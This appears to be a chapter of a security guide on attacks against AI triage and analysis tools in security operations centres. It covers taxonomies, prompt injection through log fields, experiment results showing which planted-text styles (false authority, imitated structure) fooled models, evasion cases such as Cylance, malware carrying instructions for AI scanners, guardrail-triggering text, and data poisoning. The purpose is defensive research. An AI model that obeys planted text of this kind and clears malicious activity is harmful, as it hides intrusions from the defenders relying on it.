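In the earlier example, the password guesser's text in the username field led the tool to close a true alert. The table lists eight labels for this one event.

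| Scheme | Label | What the label describes |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | Route |
| ATLAS | Defense Evasion | Harm, as the attacker's aim |
| NIST | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) | Route |
| NIST | Integrity violation (NISTAML.02) | Harm |
| OWASP LLM list | Prompt injection (1st) | Route |
| OWASP LLM list | Excessive agency (3rd) | Weakness |
| OWASP agentic list | Agent goal hijack (ASI01) | Route, and its immediate effect on the agent |
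| ATT&CK | Stealth | Harm, as the attacker's aim |

All eight labels are defensible. The route is how the attacker's influence reached the tool, here through a username that passed from a login page into a prompt. The weakness is the property of the tool that let that influence do damage. The harm is what the organisation lost, here a correct verdict and the chance to stop an intruder early. An attacker's aim is usually the same event as the harm, so ATT&CK's tactics, which describe aims, belong with the harms.

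The excessive agency label is the most debatable, because a SOC might argue that it bought the tool to close harmless alerts, so this power is not excessive. The tool's ability to close alerts without a second check still belongs in the record, because it is why one bad answer had consequences.

None of the three determines the other two. Text in the same username field might instead get the tool to disable the employee's account, which would be the same route with a different harm. An attacker could also get a true alert closed by corrupting past cases, without putting any text in the alert. And if the tool could only recommend closing an alert, a tired analyst might approve the recommendation without reading it. The route and the harm would still be the same, but part of the weakness would be how much the analyst trusted the tool.

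For this reason a record of an incident, or an entry in a threat model, should state the route, the weakness and the harm in plain words, and then add whatever labels apply. For the password guesser it might read:

- **Route:** text in the username field of a failed login, copied by the SIEM into an alert and by the tool into its prompt. ATLAS AML.T0051.001, NISTAML.015, OWASP LLM 2026 prompt injection.
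- **Weakness:** the model receives instructions and evidence in one prompt, and the tool closes alerts without a second check. OWASP LLM 2026 excessive agency for the missing check.
- **Harm:** the tool closed a true alert, and password guessing continued unobserved. NISTAML.02, ATT&CK v20 Stealth.

An engineer can use the route line to see where to mark or restrict outside text, and the incident team can use the harm line to decide where to start looking for damage. The weakness line has two parts that call for different responses. Nobody can yet fully fix the mixing of instructions and evidence, but the SOC could start requiring a second check this week before the tool closes certain kinds of alert.

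Labels alone wouldn't have produced that list of jobs. *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* (Cheah, 2026) makes a similar point about threat modelling, saying that a catalogue such as ATLAS helps identify what can go wrong but that "taxonomy alone is insufficient". Labels are also a poor basis for statistics if each analyst picks just one. Two analysts could log identical incidents differently, one as prompt injection and the other as excessive agency, and the annual report would count them as different types of incident.

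As with ATLAS releases, the record should name the edition of every scheme it cites. OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so LLM06 was excessive agency in the 2025 list, but sixth place in the 2026 list is unbounded consumption. To update an old ATT&CK label of Defense Evasion, someone has to go back to the incident and decide which of the two new tactics applies, which is much easier if the record describes what happened.

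## Prompt injection through logs, files and alerts

The password guesser who misled the example tool had access only to a login page. MITRE ATLAS divides prompt injection (AML.T0051) into three kinds, according to how the attacker's text reaches the model or takes effect.

Direct injection (AML.T0051.000) comes from a user of the model, and indirect injection (AML.T0051.001) comes from another source that the model reads during its normal work, such as a website or database. In triggered injection (AML.T0051.002), a user's action or an event on the victim's systems activates the injected text. MITRE added triggered injection in November 2025 and applies it only to agents. It labels the maturity of triggered and indirect injection "demonstrated" and that of direct injection "realized".

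Indirect and triggered injection are hard to tell apart in the example tool. It reads each alert as it reaches the front of the queue, so a burst of failed logins both delivers the text and starts the tool. With an assistant that searches the logs only when an analyst asks a question, text planted on Monday might do nothing until Thursday, when an analyst asks about failed logins and unknowingly triggers it.

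### How injection differs from jailbreaking

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. An injection replaces the instructions of whoever is operating the model, while a jailbreak gets the model to drop restrictions its maker built in, such as a refusal to write malware. One piece of text can do both, but ATLAS lists jailbreaking separately as AML.T0054 and marks it as realized.

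The difference between prompt injection and jailbreaking matters in a SOC because a triage assistant can give a wrong verdict without breaking any of its maker's rules. "This alert is harmless" is an ordinary sentence that the assistant writes thousands of times a day. A model could refuse every request for malware and still write that sentence about a break-in, so a SOC can learn little about its triage tool from a good score on a jailbreak test.

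### Evidence and instruction in the same field

Pandey and Bhujang argue that injection through logs should be its own category. Servers record hostile traffic by design, so a single web request can carry both the attempted break-in and an instruction for the model to ignore it.

Files offer more hiding places than logs. ATLAS has a separate technique for disguising injected text, LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068). It covers tiny text, text in the same colour as its background, hidden parts of web pages, and instructions in an image's pixels or a file's metadata. An analyst could look at such a file and see nothing odd. Malware authors can also put text meant for an AI analyser inside a program.

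Alerts usually contain copies of log fields, which can hold more text than expected. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes a test in which Windows recorded usernames several times longer than the limit found in online documentation. A SOC should therefore check how much text a field really holds before assuming it is too short for an injected instruction.

### The Pandey and Bhujang experiment

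Pandey and Bhujang assume an attacker who can send traffic to an organisation's public services, but has no password, no inside access and no way to edit the logs afterwards. The attacker knows that a language model processes the logs somewhere, but doesn't know the model's instructions. The model can't run commands or change anything, so the attacker can only try to corrupt the output that analysts receive.

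For each condition they used 200 artificial log entries, of which 120 recorded attacks such as database break-ins and logins with stolen passwords. They added planted text to one field of each malicious entry and left the 80 harmless entries alone. The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They tried four categories of text:

- **Direct override:** an order to disregard earlier instructions.
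- **False authority:** a claim that the text comes from the SOC's own staff.
- **Imitated structure:** text laid out as if the log had ended and an official verdict followed.
- **Disguised text:** an instruction that resembles encoded data.

The model had to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. Pandey and Bhujang ran each of these three tasks without defences and then with three common ones. Structured prompting puts tags around every field and includes a statement that the contents are untrusted data. Sanitising adds a filter that blanks out suspicious phrases. Constrained output leaves out the filter and restricts the model's answer to one of a few fixed forms. Four categories, three tasks and four levels of defence gave 48 conditions.

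The table gives the percentage of malicious entries on which the planted text succeeded. For classification, success means the model labelled an attack benign. For recommendations, it means the model advised doing nothing or argued against escalating. A summary counted as corrupted if it followed the planted instruction, left out the attack or called the activity harmless when the log showed otherwise.

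| Task | Planted text | No defence | Structured prompting | Sanitising | Constrained output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Direct override | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Classify | False authority | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Classify | Imitated structure | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| Summarise | Direct override | 7 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Summarise | False authority | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Summarise | Imitated structure | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
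| Recommend | Direct override | 9 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Recommend | False authority | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Recommend | Imitated structure | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |

Disguised text failed in every condition. The text only looked encoded and gave the model nothing to decode, so this result doesn't show that encoding never works. The main percentages have a margin of error of about 7 to 9 points, so many of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

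Direct overrides never changed a classification. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that model makers have trained against this well-known trick. A simple simulator they built from earlier research on prompt injection predicted that overrides would succeed 92% of the time without defences, so success rates from older models are a poor guide to newer ones.

The average attack success rate across all categories and tasks fell from 26.6% without defences to 17.3% with structured prompting, 13.2% with sanitising and 11.8% with constrained output. These averages make the model look more resistant than it is, because a quarter of the conditions used disguised text, which never worked, and another quarter used overrides, which seldom did. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the average fell from about 51% to about 24%.

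An attacker would choose whichever text works best, so the highest attack success rate for each task matters more than the average. For classification, the highest rate is 17% with structured prompting and 33% with constrained output, even though constrained output has the best overall average. For summaries, sanitising and constrained output are about equal, at 35% and 38%. A SOC should therefore choose a defence for each task.

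### Why summaries fared worst

Unlike a classifier, which only picks a label, a model writing a summary also selects which facts to include and emphasize, and how confidently to state them. Planted text can influence any of those choices. The summary can then describe an attack in mild terms, or report a web request but omit the attack inside it, without including anything false.

The scoring also contributed to the gap between the 96% success rate for summaries and the 17% rate for classifications. Pandey and Bhujang counted several kinds of bad summary as successful attacks, but only one kind of bad classification. The broader definition is reasonable because an omission or an understated description can still mislead an analyst, but it means the two rates aren't quite comparable.

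Pandey and Bhujang report that attacks using imitated structure corrupted 96% of undefended summaries but never produced an explicit benign label. They conclude that a monitor looking only for that label would miss nearly all of these attacks. The conclusion is sensible, but the claim that the label never appeared is doubtful, because in the example they print, the model wrote that the entry had been "classified as benign".

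### Why constraining the output backfired

In classification, structured prompting let through 15% of the false-authority attacks (about 18 of the 120 malicious entries), and constrained output let through 33% (about 40). The gap is too large to attribute to chance, and it is surprising because the constrained version included structured prompting.

Part of the explanation is that the constraint applies to the answer, and by then the model has already processed the false claim. Pandey and Bhujang add that the model had only a "binary choice", so deferring to the supposed colleague led it to choose benign more often. But their own description of the defence permits three labels (benign, suspicious and malicious), so an uncertain model could have chosen "suspicious".

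Another possible cause is that constrained output forces every answer into one of the three labels. Some vague answers that counted as neither benign nor malicious under structured prompting may therefore have become "benign". The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a fixed list of answers protects the software that reads the verdict from malformed text, but doesn't ensure that the verdict is correct.

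### What the experiment leaves open

Pandey and Bhujang tested one model at one point in time. Their logs were artificial. Real logs contain cut-off fields and vendors' own formats, which could help or hinder an attacker. They didn't test models that call tools, or attackers who see the result and try again.

They also give no results for malicious entries without planted text. The model would probably have recognised most of those attacks, since direct overrides and disguised text never produced a benign label. The missing results for the 80 harmless entries are a bigger problem. A defence can lower the attacker's success rate by making the model call everything malicious, and without those results readers can't tell whether that happened.

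GPT-4o-mini seems to lean toward treating false alarms as real attacks. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) compares models on alerts from two public datasets, with no planted text. GPT-4o-mini got 75% right on one dataset and 51.4% on the other, and most of its errors were of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 96% on the first dataset, and GPT-5 did better still. A SOC that buys a current model will get much better triage than Pandey and Bhujang's model could give, though accuracy on ordinary alerts doesn't guarantee resistance to planted text.

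The meaning of a success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose planted text works on 33% of alerts and an intrusion raises three. If the outcomes are independent, the tool closes all three alerts only about 4% of the time, so an attacker who needs to stay hidden will usually fail. An attacker who needs only one mistake, such as the tool disabling an account, succeeds about 70% of the time. Real alerts from one attacker resemble each other, so the outcomes aren't independent, but the same defence will still protect better against hiding than against a single harmful action.

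### Demonstrations on other models and a real product

SpiderLabs, LevelBlue's research team, tried indirect injection on three unnamed models. Each model had to summarise one kind of log: web requests, remote logins or failed Windows logins. Text planted in the logs told the model to change a detail, and each model complied. All three summaries gave a false source address, and one also named the wrong computer. An analyst who trusted such a summary might block an innocent party or waste time investigating a computer that nobody had attacked.

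This demonstration shows what can happen but not how often, since the page prints only successful responses. The samples date from August 2025, and the models had very short instructions with no warning about untrusted text. Still, plain orders worked here, whereas direct overrides mostly failed for Pandey and Bhujang. The aim may explain the difference, since changing one address in a summary departs less from the task than calling an attack harmless. A SOC can prevent this particular error by having ordinary software copy addresses and machine names straight from the SIEM, so the model never has to reproduce them.

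Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes a similar weakness in a commercial product, Google's cloud assistant, which followed instructions that outsiders had placed in a customer's logs. An employee who asked the assistant about recent activity could receive a summary with a link to a fake login page. The planted text stayed hidden unless the employee opened an extra panel. Tenable also warned that an attacker might be able to misuse the assistant's connections to other services.

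Tenable reported the problem in December 2024, and Google said it had fixed it by March 2025. The assistant no longer makes links in its log summaries clickable. This is a simple defence that doesn't depend on the model. It removes an easy way to exploit the weakness but doesn't make the model any better at ignoring planted text.

### Plausible claims work better than orders

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) studied agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. Like security tools, these agents read logs that outsiders can influence, and they can act on what they find. The attackers in the study planted false explanations of a fault, each pointing to a harmful repair. In 180 trials on three test applications, using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the agents chose the attacker's repair 90% of the time.

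For comparison, Pasquini and colleagues tried ten standard injection texts on the setup that had been easiest to attack, and none worked. The agent recognised the text as malicious in 54% of those trials and ignored it in most of the rest. GPT-4.1 resisted the false explanations somewhat better than GPT-4o, but the stronger of the two agent designs still failed 82% of the time when running on GPT-4.1.

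It's debatable whether this counts as prompt injection, because the agent is still trying to repair the fault, but on false evidence. That makes the attack similar to evasion, although the attacker does choose the agent's action. A filter that looks for instructions may find none in the planted text. Pasquini and colleagues report that the false explanations consistently got past three injection detectors, including products from Microsoft and Meta.

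Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, found much the same with phishing filters. They built 2,000 fake login pages by combining ten brands, 25 planted messages and eight places to put them, and gave the models each page's code, screenshot and web address. Every model recognised all ten basic pages as phishing when they contained no planted text. The most effective planted messages claimed that the page had an innocent purpose, such as security training. These messages fooled GPT-5 in 58% of cases when it had only a minimal prompt. Text hidden from human visitors generally worked better than visible text.

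The table shows how often the planted text succeeded, in percent. Koide and colleagues counted any answer other than "phishing" as a success, including refusals and garbled output, because either would disrupt an automatic filter. The last column gives false alarms on 250 ordinary websites when the researchers' defence, InjectDefuser, was switched on.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser | False alarms with InjectDefuser |
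|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9 | 10.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 4.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 75.6 | 61.7 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7 | 55.4 | 36.7 | 25.2 |

InjectDefuser wraps outside content in markers that an attacker can't predict, which makes it harder to fake the end of a page, and tells the model to treat any claim inside them only as evidence. It also looks up the real web domains of the brand on the page, so the model can check the page's address against something the attacker didn't write. Finally, it rejects answers in the wrong format.

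The defence works much better on GPT-5 than on the other models. For Gemma 3, part of the improvement is a trade-off, because the model also flags a quarter of legitimate sites. Even the 0.3% for GPT-5 is optimistic. When Koide and colleagues planted text in 25 real phishing pages, the attack succeeded against GPT-5 52% of the time with the minimal prompt and 8.9% with InjectDefuser. That test was more realistic, but it was also harder because it used only three types of message, including the most effective one.

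Koide and colleagues rated GPT-5 the highest-performing of the four models they used. Its results are a better guide to current tools than GPT-4o-mini's, but they used the August 2025 version, which was more than a year old by December 2026.

### Filters in front of the model

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter between a SOC's logs and its language model. The filter, itself a call to a language model, is meant to let through logs that describe an attack and block logs that contain instructions. A second check looks for private data in the answer.

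Koutidis and colleagues tested the filter on 200 hostile entries and 1,000 ordinary log lines. When asked to spot injections, the model alone caught 25% of the hostile entries. With the filter in front, 94.5% were caught, and the filter wrongly blocked one ordinary line. But the researchers made the hostile entries by taking requests for harmful content from jailbreak benchmarks and placing them inside realistic log lines. A request for dangerous instructions looks much more out of place in a login record than a false claim that a colleague has already cleared the alert. Nobody knows how many such false claims the filter would catch.

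The filter also raised the median time per entry from 0.31 seconds to 14.14 on a single computer, because each entry that gets through needs three calls in a row. At that speed, one computer would take about 39 hours to process the example tool's 10,000 daily alerts. If the first check read the same 4,000 tokens as the main call, the tool would need 80 million tokens a day, but it has capacity for only 60 million. Koutidis and colleagues tried using a smaller, faster model to decide which entries needed the full check, but detection fell to 58%.

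If a SOC's filter drops blocked alerts from the queue, an attacker can hide an intrusion by making the alert's text obviously malicious. Blocked alerts should instead go to an analyst, marked as containing possible injection, which is itself useful evidence.

### Removing the attacker's words

Pasquini and colleagues propose a different defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outside text before the agent reads it. During setup, the defenders send harmless marker text to their own system and see which log fields it appears in. The shield then replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels. Pasquini and colleagues report that it blocked their attacks without making the agents worse at diagnosing faults. AIOpsShield can miss fields that the setup never reached, and they recommend checking its automatically written rules by hand.

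This defence works because an agent repairing a server seldom needs to know what a visitor typed. A SOC often does, because the text of a web request may be the only sign of a break-in, such as an attempted attack on a database. The defence would still suit some alerts, such as the thirty failed logins. For those, the example tool needs to know whether the username belongs to an employee and whether all the attempts used the same one. Ordinary software can check both and give the tool the answers without the username.

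### Retraining the model

Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result of any defence designed for SOC assistants in *SecureCAI*. They retrain a model on pairs of good and bad answers, guided by written principles such as keeping an analyst's instructions separate from the contents of a file. They report that this cut the attack success rate from 80.4% to 4.3% and raised accuracy on ordinary security tasks from 91.5% to 95.1%.

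These numbers are hard to trust. The paper never names the base model, so nobody can repeat the comparison. It gives 51,750 as both the number of training pairs and the number of test samples. If these are the same attacks, the 4.3% mainly measures memorization of the training data. Ali and colleagues also report 7.9% on types of attack absent from training, which would be more meaningful if the rest of the method were clear. As printed, the training formula rewards the unsafe answers it should discourage. This may be a misprint, but the results are still too unreliable for a SOC to base a purchase on.

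### Updating defences after each failure

In *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and improve the software around it. A second language model uses records of successful attacks to rewrite the filters and rules so that they block such attacks. In tests on general-purpose agents, this reduced the attack success rate to 1.0% for indirect injection and 15.4% for direct injection. The tests used tasks that had played no part in improving the system, which makes the figures more credible than SecureCAI's.

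The method requires information about which attacks succeeded. A benchmark supplies this automatically, but a SOC would have to find out for itself. The example tool's analysts recheck only 2% of closed cases, so most successful injections would never reach the system that is supposed to learn from them. A SOC could partly make up for this by planting test alerts for which it already knows the right answer.

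### Requiring evidence for a harmless verdict

Pandey and Bhujang advise that a model cite the fields behind any benign verdict, and that it never recommend inaction without evidence that a program can check. They didn't test either rule, but both limit the damage when planted text gets past the other defences.

In the example tool's first alert, the evidence for "harmless" was a password change at 8:50. That record came from the company's own account system, where an outsider can't simply write text. Before closing the alert, ordinary code could confirm that the change happened before the failed logins. If the model based its verdict on the username or user agent, the tool would send the alert to an analyst. The rule wouldn't stop someone who happened to guess passwords just after a real password change, but it would prevent text in a username from closing an alert by itself.

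## Evasion: getting a malicious item judged harmless

An attacker can also get a malicious item judged harmless without giving the model any instructions. In evasion, the attacker changes the input so that the unaltered detector gives the wrong verdict. A malware author might rearrange a program so that an analyser no longer recognises it, or a fraudster might reword a phishing email to read like an ordinary invoice.

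The usual formal statement has two conditions. Let *D* be the detector and *x* a malicious item that it labels malicious. The attacker looks for a changed item, *x′*, such that:

- *x′* still does the harm that *x* was meant to do
- *D*(*x′*) = benign

*D* is the same function throughout. Corrupting the detector's training data would change *D* itself, so that counts as data poisoning.

### Why malware is harder to change than a picture

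An attacker trying to fool an image classifier usually has to keep the changes small enough that a person still sees the same picture. Every pixel can shift slightly and leave the picture recognizable, so the attacker can use almost any misleading change a search finds. Programs are much more fragile. One wrong byte can change an instruction and crash the program, so many of the changes that would best fool a detector are useless to a malware author.

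An attacker who modifies a malicious program must keep it working, which restricts the kind of change more than the amount. Nobody compares the new file with the old one by eye, so the change can be as large as the attacker likes. MITRE allows for this in its definition of Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043), where it writes that human perceptibility "may not always be a concern". Many file formats also have room for extra data that doesn't affect what the program does.

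Emails have fewer technical limits because any wording is valid, but a phishing email must still persuade its victim. Similarly, someone attacking the webmail account in the earlier example must still guess passwords, and the SIEM will record each attempt.

How an attacker finds a change that fools the detector depends on their access to it. ATLAS has separate entries for attackers who have the model's internals, can only query it, practise on a substitute model, or modify the input by hand. In the July 2026 data, MITRE marks only modification by hand as realized, which suggests that real attackers have managed without the mathematical methods that researchers study most.

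*Input threats*, part of OWASP's AI Exchange guide, estimates that an attacker who knows nothing about a model needs thousands of queries to evade it. It recommends limiting how many queries each user can make, except in security monitoring that must analyse all traffic. The example tool still has some protection, because an outsider who sends it failed logins never sees the verdicts. A malware author, however, can often obtain a copy of an antivirus product and test files against it in private, without a query limit.

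### The Cylance bypass

CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product from a BlackBerry subsidiary, used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or benign. In July 2019 the Australian company Skylight Cyber reported that the network relied too heavily on text associated with one harmless program. Adding some of that text to a malicious file, without changing the malicious code, was often enough to get the file classified as benign. According to Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Cylance had apparently trained the product to ignore the harmless program, perhaps because that program had caused too many false alarms.

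In its own account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Skylight claims success with all of the top ten malware for May 2019 and with close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Cylance found a 50% success rate in its own tests. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a vulnerability notice sponsored by the US government, notes that either rate would leave an attacker with little work to do. Even a much lower rate would have been serious, because a malware author can keep trying until one version passes.

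BlackBerry (2019) admitted the flaw but denied that the bypass was universal, saying that it defeated one component of the product in certain circumstances. The company added checks for tampering when the product extracts features from a file, trained the model to detect when some features had too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Skylight had published without warning Cylance first, which Loeb called irresponsible. The fix began reaching customers three days later.

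CERT expected the fix to stop the reported trick and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". At BlackBerry's request, the testing company SE Labs then altered common malware using Skylight's techniques and some others. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (September 2019) reports that the updated product caught every variation, but doesn't give the number of files tested. A test of known techniques also can't rule out unknown ones, so the result doesn't contradict CERT's prediction.

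CERT advised developers to keep using older methods, such as rules and signatures of known malware, alongside machine learning. Skylight also thought the lack of a second check had made the flaw serious. In the example tool, a scoring model and a language model both assess every alert, but the two checks aren't independent because the language model's prompt includes the score. An attacker who evades the scoring model therefore also gives the language model misleading evidence. The SOC would have to leave the score out of the prompt to get an independent second assessment.

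### Proofpoint's email scores

Proofpoint Email Protection exposed its spam scores by writing them into email headers, the technical lines that accompany each message. Researchers at Silent Break Security collected these scores and used them to train a copy of the scoring model. They studied the copy to learn which emails the real product would score favourably. Their emails went undetected by the live system, according to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS case study.

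Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much this mattered. The engine detected only spam, not malware, and the product didn't use its interim score directly for blocking. Most customers also had a newer engine that updated its scoring for each recipient in real time. A better interim score therefore didn't guarantee delivery, though Proofpoint listed every version of Email Protection as affected. Proofpoint recommended a setting that prevents outsiders from receiving scores in bounce messages, and told customers they could also remove the scores from headers.

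MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, gives the flaw a severity of 3.7 out of 10, based on a minor loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. The rating therefore covers the leaked scores but not the wrong verdicts an attacker could get by using them, which make the case an evasion.

Following OWASP's advice to hide a model's confidence would have helped here, and the advice applies to language models too. Suppose a phishing filter automatically sends a verdict and a paragraph of reasons to anyone who submits an email. An attacker could submit draft phishing emails and learn more from each reply than Silent Break Security learned from a numeric score.

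### Malware with text for AI analysers

In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a program to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the program, which its author had named Skynet. The program contained text telling any AI model that read it to ignore its instructions and report that it had found no malware.

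The text didn't work when Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both carried on with the analysis. Skynet also looked unfinished, since it displayed the data it collected instead of sending it to anyone. Check Point could only guess why the author had included the text. But it expected more such attempts, because the introduction of sandboxes (isolated machines in which analysts run suspect files) had led to hundreds of techniques for evading them, several of which Skynet used.

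Attackers can also put such text in software packages. Developers download packages from public registries such as npm, which hosts JavaScript code, and some companies have a language model check each one first. Koi Security, which sells a scanner of this kind, found an npm package that imitated a popular coding tool and stole passwords and keys from developers' machines. The package contained a line of text with an instruction to forget prior knowledge and a claim that the code was legitimate. The program never used the line, so its only plausible purpose was to influence an AI scanner.

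The Hacker News (2025) reported that developers had downloaded the package 18,988 times and that it was still available that December. The planted line probably had little to do with this, and Koi doesn't know whether it fooled any scanner. OSV's *MAL-2024-1019* (2024), a record in a public vulnerability database, had already identified the package as malicious in February 2024. But according to Koi, npm never removed it, and the databases listed only an early version, so developers who installed a later one got no warning.

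By 2026 some attackers were trying to prevent a verdict instead of obtaining a favourable one. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a program for stealing data from Macs, which the researchers attribute with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired sessions and full disks. They are formatted as an analysis tool might format its own messages, apparently to make an AI agent abandon the analysis. SentinelLABS reports no test of whether this works.

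In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026), a researcher at the software security company JFrog, reports a test involving a package from the Shai-Hulud malware campaign. The package opened with text resembling material that AI models refuse to discuss. The text was meant to trigger a guardrail, a safety layer around the model that cuts off the answer when it detects forbidden content.

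Cohen gave the file to several models through chatbots, programming interfaces and an agent. The guardrail blocked the analysis in every Claude setup. Google's Gemini chatbot identified the malware, but a guardrail blocked Gemini's answer through the programming interface. In the blocked cases, the model had often begun to describe the malware correctly before the guardrail erased its answer. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen reported both the malware and the planted text. Vendors adjust their guardrails often, so the list of affected products will change.

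Such a refusal lets the malware through if the software around the model treats "no answer" as "nothing found", but not if it sends refusals to an analyst. A refusal matches none of the example tool's verdicts, so its developers should explicitly treat every refusal as doubtful.

### Is it evasion or injection?

If text in a file causes a language model to call the file safe, the result is the same as in the Cylance case. But ATLAS classifies it as prompt injection, because Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) is labelled for predictive AI only. The wording of the entries doesn't require this split. MITRE defines adversarial data as inputs modified to produce the attacker's desired effect in a model, and Skynet's text fits that definition.

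ATLAS records the intended outcome separately, as a tactic. For example, PromptRiskDB's copy of the Skynet case study, *Malware Prototype with Embedded Prompt Injection*, lists Defense Evasion among its tactics.

The argument for classifying attacks by mechanism is that it identifies the cause. If a model obeys text in a file, the same weakness could let an attacker extract secrets or misuse the tool's powers, and showing the model more examples of malware may not fix it. Mimecast, which sells email security, argues for a strict distinction of this sort in *Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion*. Hiding text is an old trick for getting past filters, and Mimecast counts it as prompt injection only when the hidden text is an instruction to an AI system. A filter that only looks for hidden text may miss an instruction in plain view.

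An attack is injection if it makes the model stop doing its operator's task, for example by following an order to report no malware. It is evasion if the model does the task but gets it wrong, as when it examines the code, relies on a false comment about the code's purpose and concludes that the file is safe. This test is better than the attacker's intent, which Mimecast uses, because intent doesn't settle cases like Skynet, whose author presumably meant both to instruct the model and to evade detection.

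The table applies this test to the cases above.

| Case | By mechanism | Intended outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance bypass | Evasion | Harmless verdict |
| Skynet | Prompt injection | Harmless verdict |
| npm package | Injection for the order, evasion for the false assurance | Harmless verdict |
| Gaslight | Injection, since the messages pose as the tool's own | No verdict |
| Shai-Hulud package | Neither fits well, since the guardrail acts without the model obeying anything | No verdict |

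The npm package shows the main weakness of this approach. Its one line contains both an instruction and a false statement, and if a scanner judged the file harmless, nobody could easily tell which of the two was responsible. The test would also reclassify most of the false explanations in the previous section from injection to evasion.

Classifying by outcome avoids this problem, because an analyst only needs to know that the tool passed something malicious. It also lets analysts compare detectors. If a company replaced a conventional malware classifier with a language model, and attackers used planted text to get the same number of files through, a count by mechanism would show injection replacing evasion, even though the company was no more or less safe than before. But the company's engineers couldn't tell from a count by outcome alone that they now had a different weakness to fix.

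### What each choice does to incident counts

Suppose a security operations centre discovers that its language-model analyser judged 20 malicious files harmless last year. Twelve had disguised code and no text aimed at the model, five contained instructions to the model, and three contained false claims meant to mislead it. Another four files contained instructions that made the analyser reveal private data.

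If the SOC classifies by outcome, it counts 20 evasions, four exfiltrations and no prompt injections. Classifying by mechanism gives nine injections and 15 evasions, or 12 of each if false claims count as injection. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would miss OWASP's top ten on incident numbers alone, and this difference in counting may be part of the reason.

Databases also differ on whether an attack has to work to count as an incident. PromptRiskDB's copy of ATLAS labels Skynet an "Incident", even though its text failed on both models Check Point tried. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* labels that successful bypass an "Exercise", as is the Proofpoint case. The labels evidently depend on who carried out the attack. OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026) counts Gaslight as an incident on the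 grounds that it misled AI tools. That explanation is AI-generated, and SentinelLABS had reported no evidence that any tool was misled.

None of the reports on Skynet, the npm package, Gaslight or the Shai-Hulud package identifies a real organisation whose scanner passed a file because of the planted text. Successful cases may well exist, since nobody has a reason to re-examine a file once a scanner has passed it. For now, a count of these incidents mostly measures how often attackers try. A useful record would include whether the text worked, failed or was never tested.

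### What each choice does to the defence

A team that classifies these cases as injection will probably mark the file's contents as untrusted data and test the analyser with planted instructions. Those measures don't address the 12 files with disguised code. A team that classifies everything as evasion will probably collect missed malware and retrain or replace the detector, which could leave the model just as likely to follow instructions planted in the next file.

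A second detector that works differently helps in both cases. The Shai-Hulud package was exposed by signs that can be detected without a language model. One was code that ran automatically on installation, in a package that supposedly contained only type definitions. Planted text has no effect on a rule that looks for such code. Attackers can prepare for more than one kind of detector, as Skynet's author did by including checks for sandboxes, but the same file then has to defeat all of them.

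Cohen also recommends treating text aimed at an AI analyser as evidence that the file is malicious. Koi's scanner detected the npm package because of the line meant to help it evade detection. The rule will produce some false alarms, since security researchers publish examples of such text and developers include them in tests for their own scanners. A file containing such text should therefore go to an analyst, even if the model has classified it as safe.

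## Data poisoning of training sets, retrieval stores and memory

In data poisoning, an attacker alters data that a model learns from, retrieves or remembers. Unlike evasion, this can cause a tool to make mistakes on inputs the attacker never touched.

How long the effect of poisoning lasts depends mostly on what the attacker alters. The table uses entries from the July 2026 release of MITRE ATLAS. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means adding retrieved passages to a model's prompt.

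| What the attacker alters | ATLAS entry | Maturity | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, and through it the model's weights | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Realized | Until the owner retrains or replaces the model |
| A retrieval store | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | Demonstrated | Until someone removes the document |
| An agent's memory | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000) | Demonstrated | Across sessions, until someone removes the entry |
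| A conversation | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Thread (AML.T0080.001) | Demonstrated | Until the conversation ends |
| Data behind a tool | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) | Feasible | Until someone corrects the source |

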